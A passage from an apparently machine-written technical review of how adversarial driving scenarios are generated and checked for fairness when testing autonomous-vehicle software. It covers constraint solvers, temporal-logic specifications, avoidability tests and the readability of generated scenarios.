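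*Traffic Scenario Orchestration from Language via Constraint Satisfaction* (Rong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by solving the problem repeatedly during the simulation. A user describes the scenario in English, and GPT-5 translates the description into constraints. Z3, a general-purpose constraint solver, then looks for values that satisfy them all. The attacker follows the centre of its lane, and its acceleration is constant within each segment of its motion. This leaves few unknowns, so Z3 usually finds a solution in a fraction of a second. The translation takes minutes but happens only once.

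In one scenario, a car has to turn into a driveway when the vehicle under test is 50 metres behind it. With a fixed plan, the car turned while the vehicle under test was still far away, but with repeated solving it waited. Over four such scenarios, repeated solving raised the success rate by 23%. Most of the benefit came from two of them, because the trigger in the other two didn't depend on what the vehicle under test did. In one of those other two, repeated solving did slightly worse because the solver sometimes found no solution.

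Rong and colleagues also compared their system with ProSim, a learned traffic simulator that accepts instructions. Even with waypoints from the solver's plan, ProSim succeeded less often than their system, mainly because its cars reached the waypoints at the wrong time. This supports using a solver when timing matters. But the experiments had one attacker on one map, and the attacker couldn't move sideways within its lane. Rong and colleagues didn't measure realism beyond ensuring that the motion was physically possible.

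*Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to generate driving scenarios from specifications written in OpenSCENARIO DSL, such as an overtake that starts 10 to 20 metres behind another car and ends 5 to 10 metres ahead of it. A solver first produces a coarse plan from the specification. It uses answer set programming, a kind of logic programming that suits sequences of manoeuvres because it can add steps to a plan without starting again. Constraint solvers like Z3 handle numbers better but usually need a plan of fixed length. A motion planner then turns the coarse plan into driveable trajectories. The planner may deviate from the plan to avoid a collision, so a monitor checks the finished simulation and discards it if it no longer matches the specification.

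### Choosing a method

A tester can settle most cases by going through these steps in order.

1. **Measure the pass rate.** Generate 1,000 ordinary scenarios and run the monitor on them, keeping separate counts for each type of starting scene. Multiply $1/p$ by the time per scenario. If the result fits the computing budget, use rejection, because it distorts the traffic least.
2. **If passes are too rare, look at the form of the rule.** Projection suits a few quantities that change smoothly with one vehicle's controls, such as a gap, an angle or a closing speed at a given moment. It also suits exact values, as long as the program repeats the correction until the remaining error is within tolerance.
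3. **Use a solver for order and timing.** Projection can't easily turn "car A crosses before car B" into the reverse, because the positions in between may all be collisions. A solver can try both orders. It is also the right choice when an assessor wants proof that a specification is impossible.
4. **Check the finished motion with the monitor,** whichever method produced it. Apply the rejection rule to the attacker and the surrounding traffic only. Discarding runs because the vehicle under test braked in time would throw away its successes.

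The methods also combine well. Zeng and colleagues start from a diffusion sample and look for the smallest edit that satisfies the specification, so most of the surrounding traffic stays as the model generated it. They discard unsuitable samples before searching for an edit.

If a solver proves that there is no solution, the tester should remove the vehicle dynamics constraints and solve again. If there is still no solution, the rules contradict each other and someone has to rewrite them. If there is one, the specification may need a longer scenario or different starting speeds. Raising a car's braking limit beyond what tyres can provide would also produce a solution, but the test would not be useful. If the solver runs out of time, it hasn't shown whether a solution exists. Rong and colleagues stop theirs after 10 seconds.

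When projection or another gradient method fails, the next step is to try a different starting point. After each failed round, Zeng and colleagues multiply the weights of the broken rules by four, for up to four rounds. If that doesn't work, they restart from the best of 585 simple manoeuvres, such as braking and then moving over by half a lane. In an earlier run, these restarts raised the success rate by only about one percentage point, so trying a new seed may be a better use of time. Some situations remain difficult, such as those with turning vehicles, where their method succeeded in 13% of attempts on nuScenes and at most 2% on CommonRoad.

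The tester can also loosen a numerical requirement. Rong and colleagues do this automatically, trying wider tolerances until the solver finds a solution or reaches the maximum. The test record has to include the tolerance the solver needed, because a cut-in at 12 metres doesn't show how the vehicle handles one at 10. If nothing works, the specification counts as untested. For Klischat's merging lanes, a vehicle that passed every available test would have passed 71 out of 71, but another 49 specifications were impossible within 8.5 seconds.

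## Keeping the attack fair to the vehicle under test

A method that can force a collision can also force an unavoidable one. Suppose an attacker cuts in 5 metres ahead of the vehicle under test while driving 10 m/s slower. To avoid a collision, the vehicle would have to brake immediately at 10 m/s², which is more than most tyres allow. Good and bad driving software would both crash, so the crash doesn't reveal a fault that a developer could fix.

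Regulators separate preventable crashes from unpreventable ones. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* explains that UN Regulation 157 does this with simulated drivers. If the simulated driver can prevent the crash, the automated system must avoid it too. Otherwise, the system can only make the impact less severe. According to UN News, the global regulation of June 2026 requires automated driving to match or exceed a competent human driver. A collision rate that mixes preventable and unpreventable crashes, like the one Li and colleagues report for CCFM, can't show whether a vehicle meets such a requirement.

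A scenario is avoidable if the vehicle under test could prevent the collision by reacting once the danger is visible. Earlier reactions don't count, because a driver who knew the future could avoid almost any crash by slowing down early.

### How a shared score spoils the attack

A tester can show that a scenario is avoidable by generating an escape together with the attack. Guided diffusion models such as CTG++ can do this because they generate the motion of every vehicle, including a stand-in for the vehicle under test. The tester adds an attack term to a safety term and optimises the sum. Zeng and colleagues describe two problems with this approach.

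The safety term can move the attacker out of the way. A gap is the difference between two positions, so a term that requires a gap 6 metres wider pushes the attacker forward as hard as it pushes the vehicle under test back. If both move equally, half of the vehicle's apparent response comes from a weaker attack. In the extreme case, the scenario ends safely because no attack is left.

The attacker can also become more aggressive as the vehicle under test reacts. Its term rewards being dangerously close to that vehicle, so when the vehicle brakes to get away, the attacker has to brake harder to stay close. In a cut-in that Zeng and colleagues generated on the US-101 motorway, the attacker ended up braking to a standstill. A vehicle that hadn't reacted would have hit it, although the rules required only an unsafe gap.

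Many newer methods avoid both problems by running the real driving software as a separate program. As a result, their output doesn't include an escape path for the vehicle, so the tester has to show in some other way that the crash was avoidable.

### Earlier tests of avoidability

After STRIVE, the latent search of Rempe and colleagues, finds an attack, it searches for a motion of the vehicle under test that avoids the collision, while keeping the other vehicles close to their attacking trajectories. If the search fails, the tester discards the scenario. The search found an escape for 86.8% of the collisions with a rule-based driving system. Escapes were hardest to find for collisions from behind, often because the following driver was negligent. But the search adjusts all six seconds of motion at once, so the escape can begin before anyone could have seen the danger.

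Chen, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *FREA*, limit the attack while training the attacker. They estimate the largest feasible region, which is the set of states from which some way of driving keeps the vehicle under test at a safe distance from everyone else. For a state $s$, they define

$$V(s) = \min_{\pi}\,\max_{t}\,h(s_t),$$

where $\pi$ is a way of driving and $h$ is −1 while the nearest vehicle is beyond a set distance and positive once it is closer. If $V(s)$ is negative, an escape exists. A neural network learns $V$ from drives by several different algorithms, because one algorithm's drives would show only the escapes that it happens to use. The attacker then earns its reward for dangerous driving only while the vehicle under test stays inside the region. Outside it, training pushes the attacker to give the vehicle room again.

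At simulated junctions, FREA's limit reduced the collision rate from 37.5% to 5.0%. The infeasible ratio, which measures how often the vehicle under test had no escape, fell only from 35.6% to 31.1%. "No escape" means that the vehicle cannot avoid coming closer than the set distance, which need not result in a crash. The limit also made comparisons between driving systems more consistent. Without it, the driving system PlanT crashed in 61% or 45% of runs, depending on which system the attacker had trained against. With it, the rates were 10% and 9%. Chen and colleagues warn that their estimate of the region is unstable when data are limited and that their attackers tend to break traffic rules.

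A third approach replays the attack against a reference driver. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (Xiao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) keeps the attacker's trajectory fixed and lets a model of a careful and competent driver control the speed of the vehicle under test. It blames the driving software for a crash only if the reference driver avoids it. The main reference driver is the fuzzy safety model from Regulation 157, which, after a reaction delay, brakes harder as the danger grows.

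On nuScenes, the reference driver avoided 88.7% of the collisions generated by CARS, which comes from the same work, but 44.8% of those from SAFE-SIM and only 7.3% of those from STRIVE. The last figure is far below STRIVE's own 86.8%, but the experiments differ, and so do the escapes they allow. STRIVE's search is given the attack in advance and can steer, whereas the reference driver can only brake along a fixed path. STRIVE's most common collisions were head-on, which braking rarely prevents.

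The choice of reference driver also matters for CARS. Two models other than its main reference avoided 79.7% and 97.1% of its collisions. All three models avoided the same 73.8%, and none of them avoided 2.2%. At German roundabouts, the main reference avoided only 57.5%. Some of the remaining collisions may have been avoidable by steering, so the test is more reliable for showing that the software was at fault than for ruling it out.

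de Gelder and Op den Camp found a similar dependence in the three scenario types of Regulation 157, where the effect of the chosen parameters varied with the driver model and the pass criteria. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) treats preventability as a probability. It simulates a skilled and attentive driver many times and finds the parameter values at which the driver's chance of avoiding the collision exceeds a threshold.

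There are also quick rules of thumb for judging whether a crash was avoidable. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) counts a collision as avoidable if, at any moment in the last two seconds before impact, the vehicle had 5 metres of free space to the side or enough clear road to stop at 6.5 m/s² with 1.5 metres to spare. At 20 m/s, the vehicle needs about 32 metres of clear road to meet the second condition. If it has 50 metres until another car swerves in half a second before impact, the rule counts the crash as avoidable because the vehicle had room to stop two seconds before impact, even though it had no reason to brake then. The paper treats the resulting rate of avoidable collisions as weak evidence.

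### Which rule may move which vehicle

Zeng and colleagues build fairness into the specification. They write each scenario type as a set of rules in signal temporal logic, and each rule names one road user whose motion it may change and any others whose motion it may only read. For example, one rule requires the vehicle under test to stay at least 0.5 metres behind the attacker. When the program computes the gradient of this rule, it treats the attacker's positions as constants, so the rule can slow the vehicle under test but can't push the attacker away.

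The order of solving prevents the chase:

1. The program starts from a seed, a complete scene in which the vehicle under test neither hits anyone nor leaves the road.
2. It changes the attacker's motion as little as possible until the attacker's rules hold. Meanwhile, the vehicle under test keeps its seed motion, as if it hadn't noticed anything.
3. It finds the onset, which is the first moment at which the attack is visible according to a separate rule. If there is no onset, it rejects the result.
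4. It fixes the attacker and changes the motion of the vehicle under test, again as little as possible. The change can begin only at the *release*, 0.6 seconds after the onset.
5. A monitor checks every rule exactly, then accepts or rejects the scenario.

All other road users keep their seed motion throughout. A type checker also rejects a specification if a rule for the vehicle under test depends on the attacker's behavior before the onset. For example, it rejects "stay clear of the attacker from 0 to 5 seconds" but accepts "stay clear of the attacker from the release to the end". The check uses only the formula, so it can run before anyone generates a scenario.

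If the monitor accepts a scenario, the generated motion of the vehicle under test shows that an escape exists. But the optimiser has access to the attacker's motion after the release, which a real driver wouldn't know in advance, so Zeng and colleagues ran a separate check in which the vehicle simply brakes in its lane from the moment of release.

### The lead-vehicle braking specification

In this scenario type, the attacker drives ahead of the vehicle under test and brakes hard. The scenario lasts 5 seconds and has ten rules.

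| Rule | May change | May only read | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet start | check only | – | The attacker does not already brake harder than 2 m/s² for 0.4 s in the first 0.8 s |
| Attack | attacker | vehicle under test | The attacker brakes harder than 3.5 m/s² for 1 s, starting between 0.8 and 2 s, and the vehicle under test would hit it at 2.4 s or later if it did not react |
| Attacker's lane | attacker | lane of the vehicle under test | Within 0.8 m of the lane centre from 0.8 s |
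| Attacker's road | attacker | – | On the road from 0.8 s |
| Attacker and others | attacker | other road users | More than 0.3 m apart throughout |
| Visibility | sets the onset | – | The attacker brakes harder than 2 m/s² for 0.4 s |
| Response | vehicle under test | attacker | From the release, more than 0.5 m behind the attacker and no contact |
| Own lane | vehicle under test | – | Within 0.8 m of the lane centre from the release |
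| Response and others | vehicle under test | other road users | More than 0.3 m apart from the release, unless another vehicle runs into it from behind |
| Own road | vehicle under test | – | On the road from the release |

Suppose both cars travel at 15 m/s, 20 metres apart. For the first 0.8 seconds, the attacker keeps its seed motion. The solver isn't allowed to edit that part of the scene, so the quiet-start rule only checks that the attacker isn't braking yet.

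At 1.0 seconds the attacker starts braking at 4 m/s². If the vehicle under test kept its speed, it would hit the attacker at about 4.2 seconds, so the attack rule holds. The attacker's lane and road rules keep the threat in front of the vehicle under test, and the rule about other road users prevents the attacker from causing a second accident.

The visibility rule puts the onset at 1.0 seconds, because the attacker brakes harder than 2 m/s² for the next 0.4 seconds. The release is at 1.6 seconds, after which the last four rules in the table apply. The vehicle under test can't escape by changing lanes or leaving the road, so in practice it has to brake. Braking at about 2.9 m/s² is enough to stop just behind the attacker.

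The rules require less braking because they only cover the first 5 seconds. Braking at about 2.1 m/s² keeps the gap above 0.5 metres until then, but the vehicle is still moving at 7.7 m/s behind a stationary car and will hit it a moment later. A solver that looks for the smallest change will tend to find such responses. Harder braking would have prevented the crash here, so the scenario is still fair, but a tester who wants proof that a crash was avoidable should continue the check until both cars have stopped or the gap is no longer shrinking.

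The cut-in specification does include a rule for this, which requires the vehicle under test to regain a safe following distance by the end. It also defines danger differently, requiring an unsafe gap but forbidding a collision even if the vehicle under test doesn't react. Suppose both cars travel at 15 m/s. When the attacker enters the lane, the gap must be at least 12 metres, which is enough for a follower that can brake at 4.5 m/s². Later, as long as the vehicle under test hasn't reacted, the gap must become too short even for a follower that can brake at 8 m/s². The attacker can achieve this by slowing to 10 m/s with less than 15 metres between them.

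### The test with independent judges

Zeng and colleagues tested the method on 400 cases, 100 for each combination of two scenario types and two data sources, nuScenes and CommonRoad. The nuScenes seeds were samples from CTG++. On CommonRoad, the other road users followed their given trajectories, and a learned planner generated the motion of the vehicle under test.

Separate programs, called judges, checked whether each result was valid. The threat had to be real and its onset visible, the vehicle under test had to have an escape, and the attacker had to stay on the road and clear of others. On CommonRoad, a public tool also checked that the motion was driveable. A result counted only if the unedited seed failed the same test. The judges shared no code with the specifications, but the same team wrote both, so the judges can't detect a misconception about fair attacks that is built into both.

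| Method | CommonRoad cut-in | CommonRoad braking | nuScenes cut-in | nuScenes braking | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 52% | 90% | 69% | 73% | 71% |
| Hand-weighted score | 38% | 62% | 63% | 67% | 57% |
| Both vehicles solved together | 43% | 85% | 65% | 70% | 66% |
| Rules may move either vehicle | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% |

The full method leads the hand-weighted score by 14 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 9 to 18. Most of that lead comes from CommonRoad. On nuScenes the lead is 6 points, and the lower end of the interval is 1. The hand-weighted score also needed separately tuned weights for each scenario type, while the full method used one set of parameters for all of them.

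When each rule could move either vehicle, the solver satisfied the rules the easiest way, by moving the attacker back toward its seed motion. The attacker ended up at most 1.9 to 4.2 metres from that motion, compared with 14.1 to 19.1 metres in the full method. A shared score can still work, despite the fall from 71% to 1% here. The hand-weighted score also lets its terms move both vehicles, and it reached 57% because someone had tuned its weights until the attack survived. Specifying which vehicle each rule can move makes that tuning unnecessary.

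Solving both vehicles together lowers the result in the table by only 5 points, which understates the damage. In 41% of the cut-ins on each data source, the attacker's path now led to a collision with a vehicle that didn't react. With the proper order, this happened in 1% of cases on CommonRoad and never on nuScenes. The judges don't reject such collisions, so some of these cut-ins still counted as valid. The monitor does reject them, and its acceptance rate fell from 51% to 32%. The accepted scenarios were all still avoidable, but the attacker had performed a different manoeuvre from the one specified. Each solver run also took nearly twice as long.

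Holding the vehicle under test to its seed until the release makes the escape believable. In a related run without this restriction, the vehicle deviated from its seed before the onset in 87% of 400 CommonRoad cases. The restriction made no difference to the success rate, because the judges don't penalise early reactions.

Zeng and colleagues also ran CTG++ with its published guidance on the 200 nuScenes cases. The judges found 1 valid scenario in 100 cut-in attempts and 27 in 100 braking attempts. Five runs with different settings produced 500 outputs, and in every one the vehicle under test reacted before the attack was visible. This is expected because CTG++ guides all vehicles together. It was designed for controllable traffic, and its published collision and stopping penalties don't require the vehicle under test to wait until the attack is visible before reacting. Its low score therefore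 reflects a different goal as well as a weaker method.

In the separate braking check, the vehicle under test avoided a collision in all 284 valid scenarios from the full method and never needed to brake harder than 2.0 m/s². This is good evidence that the attacks were fair within the 5-second window, but it also shows that they were mild.

### The monitor as a gate

For a tester, the useful question is whether to trust the monitor when there are no judges. Its decisions on the 400 cases were as follows:

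| | Judges: valid | Judges: invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor accepted | 203 | 1 |
| Monitor rejected | 81 | 115 |

An accepted scenario is almost certainly valid by the judges' standard. The only exception was a CommonRoad cut-in that only the driveability tool rejected. In a second run with a choice of five seeds per case, all 115 accepted scenarios were valid.

The monitor also wrongly rejected 81 of the 284 valid scenarios, or 29%. It is usually better for a monitor to be too strict than too lenient, because an unfair scenario can lead engineers to look for a fault that doesn't exist, while rejecting a fair one wastes some computing time. But if the monitor rejects mostly hard attacks, the remaining test set makes the vehicle look better than it is, so the tester should also check a sample of the rejected scenarios.

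The hand-weighted score has no such gate. About 170 of its 400 outputs were invalid, and they were not marked as such. A tester could use the judges to filter them out and keep the other 230, which is more than the 203 that pass the monitor's gate. If the judges filter the outputs of both methods, the full method still has more left, 284 compared with 230. Part of the benefit of Zeng and colleagues' approach therefore comes from checking the output.

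### How often learned planners failed

A fair scenario is useful only if some driving software fails in it. Zeng and colleagues ran two learned planners and a simpler reactive one on 100 valid scenarios from each data source and, for comparison, on the unedited seeds (99 for the reactive planner). A planner fails if it is at fault in a collision or leaves the driveable area.

| Data source | Planner | Generated scenarios | Unedited seeds |
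|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | Diffusion Planner | 6% | 0% |
| nuScenes | Flow Planner | 17% | 2% |
| CommonRoad | Diffusion Planner | 13% | 3% |
| CommonRoad | Flow Planner | 18% | 4% |
| CommonRoad | Reactive planner | 8% | 1% |

Almost all the additional failures of the learned planners were collisions with the attacker. In the nuScenes braking scenarios of the main test, the vehicle under test typically needed to brake at only 0.5 m/s² to avoid the attacker. A crash in such a scenario shows a weakness in the planner rather than an impossible test.

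Scenarios from a retuned version of the hand-weighted score made the planners fail more often, in 11% of cases for Diffusion Planner and 46% for Flow Planner on nuScenes. The judges passed these scenarios too, so the higher rates come from stronger attacks, not unfair ones. A tester can make Zeng and colleagues' attacks harder by changing a constant in the specification.

The escape may not be available to the software under test, because the generated vehicle follows its seed until the release, while a real planner may drive differently from the start. In the earlier braking example, a planner that accelerates at 1 m/s² for the first 1.6 seconds is 1.3 metres further on and 1.6 m/s faster at the release. It then needs to brake at 3.7 m/s² instead of 2.9 to stop behind the attacker. That braking is still easy, but in a scenario close to the limit, the crash could become unavoidable. To rule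 this out, the tester can repeat the braking check from the planner's own position and speed at the release. If the planner's acceleration made the crash unavoidable, the tester may still want to count it as the planner's fault, but should record it separately.

The success rate also depends heavily on the situation. Across all available cases, lead-vehicle braking succeeded in 56% to 80% of attempts and cut-ins in 24% to 57%. Left turns across the path of the vehicle under test succeeded far less often, as did pedestrian crossings, which succeeded in 15% of attempts on nuScenes. Timing is probably part of the difficulty. A turning attacker has to stay within 0.8 metres of its turning lane, reach the crossing point at the right moment and still leave room to brake.

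Junctions and crossings are also rare in the recordings, so these rates come from a few dozen cases. The planner results come from even fewer. Diffusion Planner failed 50 percentage points more often on the four turning scenarios than on their seeds. On the eleven pedestrian crossings, the increase was 20 points, with an interval that includes zero.

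## Making generated scenarios readable and adjustable again

An engineer investigating a crash in a generated scenario needs to know what the attacker did and be able to vary it, which is hard to do from a list of coordinates. Testers can make the scenario readable and adjustable again by measuring the finished motion, training a model with a few meaningful inputs, treating the constants in a written rule as settings, or having a language model write the scenario as code.

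These methods explain different things. "The attacker cut in 8 metres ahead and braked" describes what happened in the scenario, while "The rule required an unsafe gap" gives the reason the program produced it. Neither explains why the network also made a van two lanes away slow down, and only the work on learned parameters comes close to explaining that.

### Measuring a finished cut-in

A program first has to recognise the manoeuvre. *Generation of Multiple Types of Driving Scenarios with Variational Autoencoders* (2025) describes a two-stage method for motorway recordings, which would also work on generated scenes. Written rules pick out candidate manoeuvres from the distance along the road, and a trained classifier then checks the sideways movement. Before the second stage, the program corrects for bends and smooths the signals. The smoothing could also flatten the signal from short,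 sharp braking.

The program can store its measurements in OpenSCENARIO, a file format that common simulators can run, published by the standards body ASAM. According to *Txt2Sce* (2025), a file declares parameters, lists the road users and contains a storyboard, which links actions to the conditions that start them. A separate file describes the road. *Automatic lane change scenario extraction and generation of scenarios in OpenX format* (2022) shows how to produce both files from recordings automatically.

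The related paper *Parameterisation of lane-change scenarios from real-world data* measures the attacker at four control points: the start of the scenario, the start and end of the lane change, and the end of the scenario. At each point after the first, the program records the attacker's speed, the distance travelled and the time taken. It turns these into instructions such as "after 40 metres, change speed to 20 m/s over 2 seconds". Another instruction starts the lane change when the distance between the two vehicles reaches a trigger value. A cut-in has 18 parameters, including lanes and offsets.

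Suppose a generator produces a cut-in. The vehicle under test drives at a steady 20 m/s, and the attacker is 8 metres ahead in the next lane, also at 20 m/s. After 2 seconds, the attacker starts to change lanes. It slows evenly to 17 m/s by the middle of the lane change, then speeds back up to 20 m/s by the end.

| Moment | Time | Attacker's speed | Distance travelled | Gap as generated | Gap as rebuilt |
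|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 s | 20 m/s | 0 m | 8.0 m | 8.0 m |
| Lane change starts | 2.0 s | 20 m/s | 40.0 m | 8.0 m | 8.0 m |
| Halfway (not a control point) | 3.25 s | 17 m/s | 63.1 m | 6.1 m | 8.0 m |
| Lane change ends | 4.5 s | 20 m/s | 86.3 m | 4.3 m | 8.0 m |
| End | 6.0 s | 20 m/s | 116.3 m | 4.3 m | 8.0 m |

The rebuilt attacker never slows down, because its speed was 20 m/s at all four control points. In the generated scene, the time to collision fell to 2.0 seconds. In the rebuilt scene, the cars don't approach each other at all, so the conversion removed the danger.

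A program can detect this loss from the stored numbers. The attacker covered 46.3 metres in the 2.5 seconds of the lane change, an average of 18.5 m/s, although its speed was 20 m/s at the start and end. Adding a control point at the slowest moment would repair this example but would require three more parameters. The new point wouldn't restore anything that the parameters leave out. If the attacker slowed for a lorry that isn't in the file, an engineer may mistake the braking for an attack.

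Errors of this size occur with real data. In *Parameterisation of lane-change scenarios from real-world data*, the four-point versions of the two recorded cut-ins had typical errors along the road of 0.82 and 3.92, presumably in metres. Both errors were smaller than those of the two-point versions, although one sentence in the paper suggests otherwise for the second cut-in. The larger error is about half the gap in the example above, so a tester should also run the monitor on the rebuilt scenario and compare its smallest gap and time to collision with the original's.

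Once the scenario has named parameters, the tester can change them, but one change may have several effects. In the same paper, lowering the attacker's speed by 2 m/s at three control points made a cut-in riskier, and raising it by 2 or 4 m/s made it milder. This also moved the start of the lane change, because a slower attacker takes longer to reach the trigger distance. In the example with the 8-metre gap, a distance trigger would fire immediately, so the file would need a time trigger instead.

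Like any fixed plan, a rebuilt scenario can also fail if the vehicle under test drives differently than expected. In *Scenario Orchestration for Closed-loop Policy Evaluation of Autonomous Driving*, Rong, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran scripted scenarios against two rule-based drivers that the scripts had not been prepared for. The intended cut-in occurred in one of three runs on average, and in all three when a program kept adjusting the surrounding cars. They record whether the scenario occurred separately from how the vehicle responded, so a cut-in that never happened doesn't count as a pass.

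### Parameters that a network learns

A developer can train a network to describe each manoeuvre with a few numbers, rather than choosing the quantities by hand, and then check whether the numbers are interpretable. Krajewski, Moers and colleagues did this for lane changes in *Data-Driven Maneuver Modeling using Generative Adversarial Networks and Variational Autoencoder* (2018). The review *Data-driven Traffic Simulation* (2023) reports that the latent space of their adversarial network was more intuitive and more disentangled than the autoencoder's. In a disentangled latent space, each number controls one aspect of the motion.

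In 2019, Krajewski and others added a layer to the autoencoder that outputs Bézier curves, which made the trajectories smoother and more accurate. A cubic Bézier curve, for example, needs only four points:

$$B(u) = (1-u)^3P_0 + 3(1-u)^2u\,P_1 + 3(1-u)u^2P_2 + u^3P_3, \qquad 0 \le u \le 1.$$

The curve starts at $P_0$ and ends at $P_3$, so those two points are easy to interpret. $P_1$ and $P_2$ bend the curve but usually don't lie on it. The network computes these points from a latent vector, so a smooth curve doesn't by itself make the latent numbers meaningful.

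Early results on other models were mixed. *A New Multi-vehicle Trajectory Generator to Simulate Vehicle-to-Vehicle Encounters* (2018) tested InfoGAN, an adversarial network designed to learn meaningful codes. Changing some of its codes barely changed the trajectories, but the codes in the paper's own autoencoder controlled where two vehicles met and which directions they drove.

*Multi-Agent Scenario Generation in Roundabouts with a Transformer-enhanced Conditional Variational Autoencoder* (2025) reports a similar experiment, in which each latent number was varied from −3 to 3 while the others stayed at zero. Five of them had a distinct effect on how two vehicles interacted. One changed whether the first vehicle slowed before entering the roundabout but left its path roughly the same. Being able to adjust this is useful for testing, but the same change could have a different effect when the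 other latent numbers are not zero, which the experiment did not cover.

A developer can also assign a meaning during training. Mammen, Kayatas and Wagner, in *Guided Latent Spaces for Controllable Multi-Scenario Generation in Autonomous Driving*, reserved one latent number, $z_{\text{type}}$, for the type of manoeuvre. They gave each of six types a centre $\mu_y$ and added the penalty

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[(z_{\text{type}} - \mu_y)^2\right]$$

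to the training loss. A tester can then request a cut-in from the left by setting $z_{\text{type}}$ near the centre for that type. A separate classifier disagreed with the requested type in at most 2% of cases. Speed ended up mostly in another latent number, although nothing in the training had asked for that.

The newer study by Mammen and colleagues, which found that steering through latent numbers is unreliable, also compares the autoencoder with principal component analysis, a standard linear method. The table shows the share of each quantity's variation that the best single number explains.

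| Quantity | Autoencoder | Linear method |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways position at the start | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Sideways position at the end | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Speed at the start | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Speed at the end | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Change in speed | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Duration of each phase | below 0.16 | below 0.16 |

The autoencoder is modestly better than the linear method for positions and barely better for final speed. The linear method is clearly better for the change in speed. Neither has a usable setting for timing, which matters a great deal in a cut-in.

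Linear components can keep nearly all the variation in a data set and still lose what makes a scenario dangerous. *Efficient Virtuoso* (2025), which deals with planning rather than test generation, keeps over 99.97% of the variance in its training trajectories with 16 components, and relates some of these components to length, speed and curvature. But if positions in a data set have a standard deviation of 40 metres, losing 0.03% of the variance means a typical error of 0.7 metres. An error that size may not matter for a route, but it could turn a near miss into a collision.

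A stricter option is to use a hand-written motion model as part of the decoder, so that the encoder's latent numbers have to be named quantities such as the initial speed. However, the motion model brings back the template's assumptions about the shape of the manoeuvre.

Most of this work also covers very little traffic. The autoencoder in *Generation of Multiple Types of Driving Scenarios with Variational Autoencoders* needs only ten latent numbers because it describes a single vehicle's speed and sideways position. Since it doesn't model other vehicles, those numbers can't be used to explain why a second driver reacted.

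### Constants in a rule as settings

A rule in signal temporal logic contains named quantities with units. Zeng and colleagues' cut-in specification, for example, requires a gap of between 1 and 15 metres after the lane change. A tester who wants closer cut-ins can lower the 15-metre limit without knowing anything about the generator's latent vector.

Zeng and colleagues tested this with the severity of lead-vehicle braking. With their original specification, the solver chose the lightest braking that would make the vehicle under test hit the attacker if it didn't react. They then added a condition with a constant $a$. The attacker has to brake to a standstill, and at the moment when the vehicle under test may first respond, stopping behind the attacker must already require more than $a$. These are the results for the same 100 nuScenes cases:

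| Constant $a$ | Valid scenarios | Valid and accepted by the monitor | Median braking needed | Valid scenarios needing at least 2 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73 | 46 | 0.50 m/s² | 1 |
| 2 m/s² | 72 | 46 | 1.50 m/s² | 24 |
| 3 m/s² | 68 | 38 | 1.75 m/s² | 32 |
| 4 m/s² | 64 | 33 | 2.00 m/s² | 33 |

Most of the increase comes from adding the condition at all. Raising the constant from 2 to 4 m/s² increases the median by only 0.5 m/s², so a tester can't treat the constant as the braking that the scenario will require. One reason is that the condition concerns the braking needed to stop behind the attacker, while the measurement is only the braking needed to avoid contact within the 5-second scenario. In the braking example from the fairness check, stopping behind the attacker required 2.9 m/s² and avoiding contact required 2.1 m/s².

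The harder setting also yields fewer scenarios. The specification limits the vehicle under test to 4.5 m/s² of braking and delays its response by 0.6 seconds. As the attack gets harder, fewer versions of it remain avoidable within these limits, so the solver more often fails to find one.

In the nuScenes braking scenarios, the constant had a clear effect on only one of the two learned planners. On the 64 cases valid at 4 m/s², Flow Planner's failure rate rose from 13% in the original scenarios to 42% in the harder ones. Diffusion Planner's rose only from 8% to 11%, which may be chance. On CommonRoad, both planners failed much more often with the harder setting, with failure rates rising from 14% to 57% for Flow Planner and from 9% to 28% for Diffusion Planner.

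Another constant had almost exactly its stated effect. To produce training examples for a planner, Zeng and colleagues required the generated vehicle under test to keep a headway of 1.5 seconds soon after the attack became visible. The median smallest headway was 1.51 seconds, because the solver makes minimal edits, which tend to stop at the limit. A hand-weighted score with the same target produced 1.63 seconds, because its penalty was weighed against other terms.

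Such a constant both adjusts a scenario and documents the reason for it. If the file includes the specification and the monitor's margins, an assessor can see which attack the tester requested and by how much the scenario met each requirement. The assessor still can't see why the rest of the traffic looks as it does, because that comes from the seed.

### Scenario code written by a language model

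Writing specifications takes expertise, so several systems have a language model do it. Many of them produce code in Scenic, a programming language for describing scenes that lets an author specify, for example, that a pedestrian starts 10 to 20 metres ahead. The generated code is a template with named ranges. *Text2Scenario* (2025) produces OpenSCENARIO files instead. Its language model fills in a structured list of scenario elements, and an ordinary program assembles the file from matching pieces of code.

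ChatScene (2024) has a language model describe a dangerous situation, then assembles Scenic code from a library of snippets. *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents ScenGE, which starts from a harmless scene, such as a car driving round a corner. ScenGE looks up relevant material from 27 traffic regulations, 100 driving-test questions and 14 pre-crash scenarios. A language model uses this material to choose an attacker, its position and behaviour, the road type and the traffic lights. A program then puts these choices into a Scenic template.

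ScenGE then makes the scenario harder through edits that are much less readable. It selects the four of ten background vehicles that are most relevant to the attacker and the vehicle under test. An optimiser edits 60% of each selected vehicle's trajectory, centred on the moment when that vehicle is most relevant. The edits are meant to restrict the escape routes of the vehicle under test and block its view. The Scenic code describes the original threat but contains no named parameter for these edits, so an engineer has to measure them separately.

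Liu and colleagues compared the systems on 800 scenarios each, using three driving agents trained by reinforcement learning. The average collision rate was 82.0% with ScenGE and 75.1% with ChatScene. Neither figure separates avoidable crashes from unavoidable ones.

AnchorDrive, the system that guides diffusion through a few anchor points, instead uses one language model to drive the vehicle under test and the attacker, and another to assess the result, according to Zeng and colleagues. A diffusion model then regenerates the motion of every road user. The finished scenario again consists of trajectories, so a tester who wants to change the gap has to measure it first.

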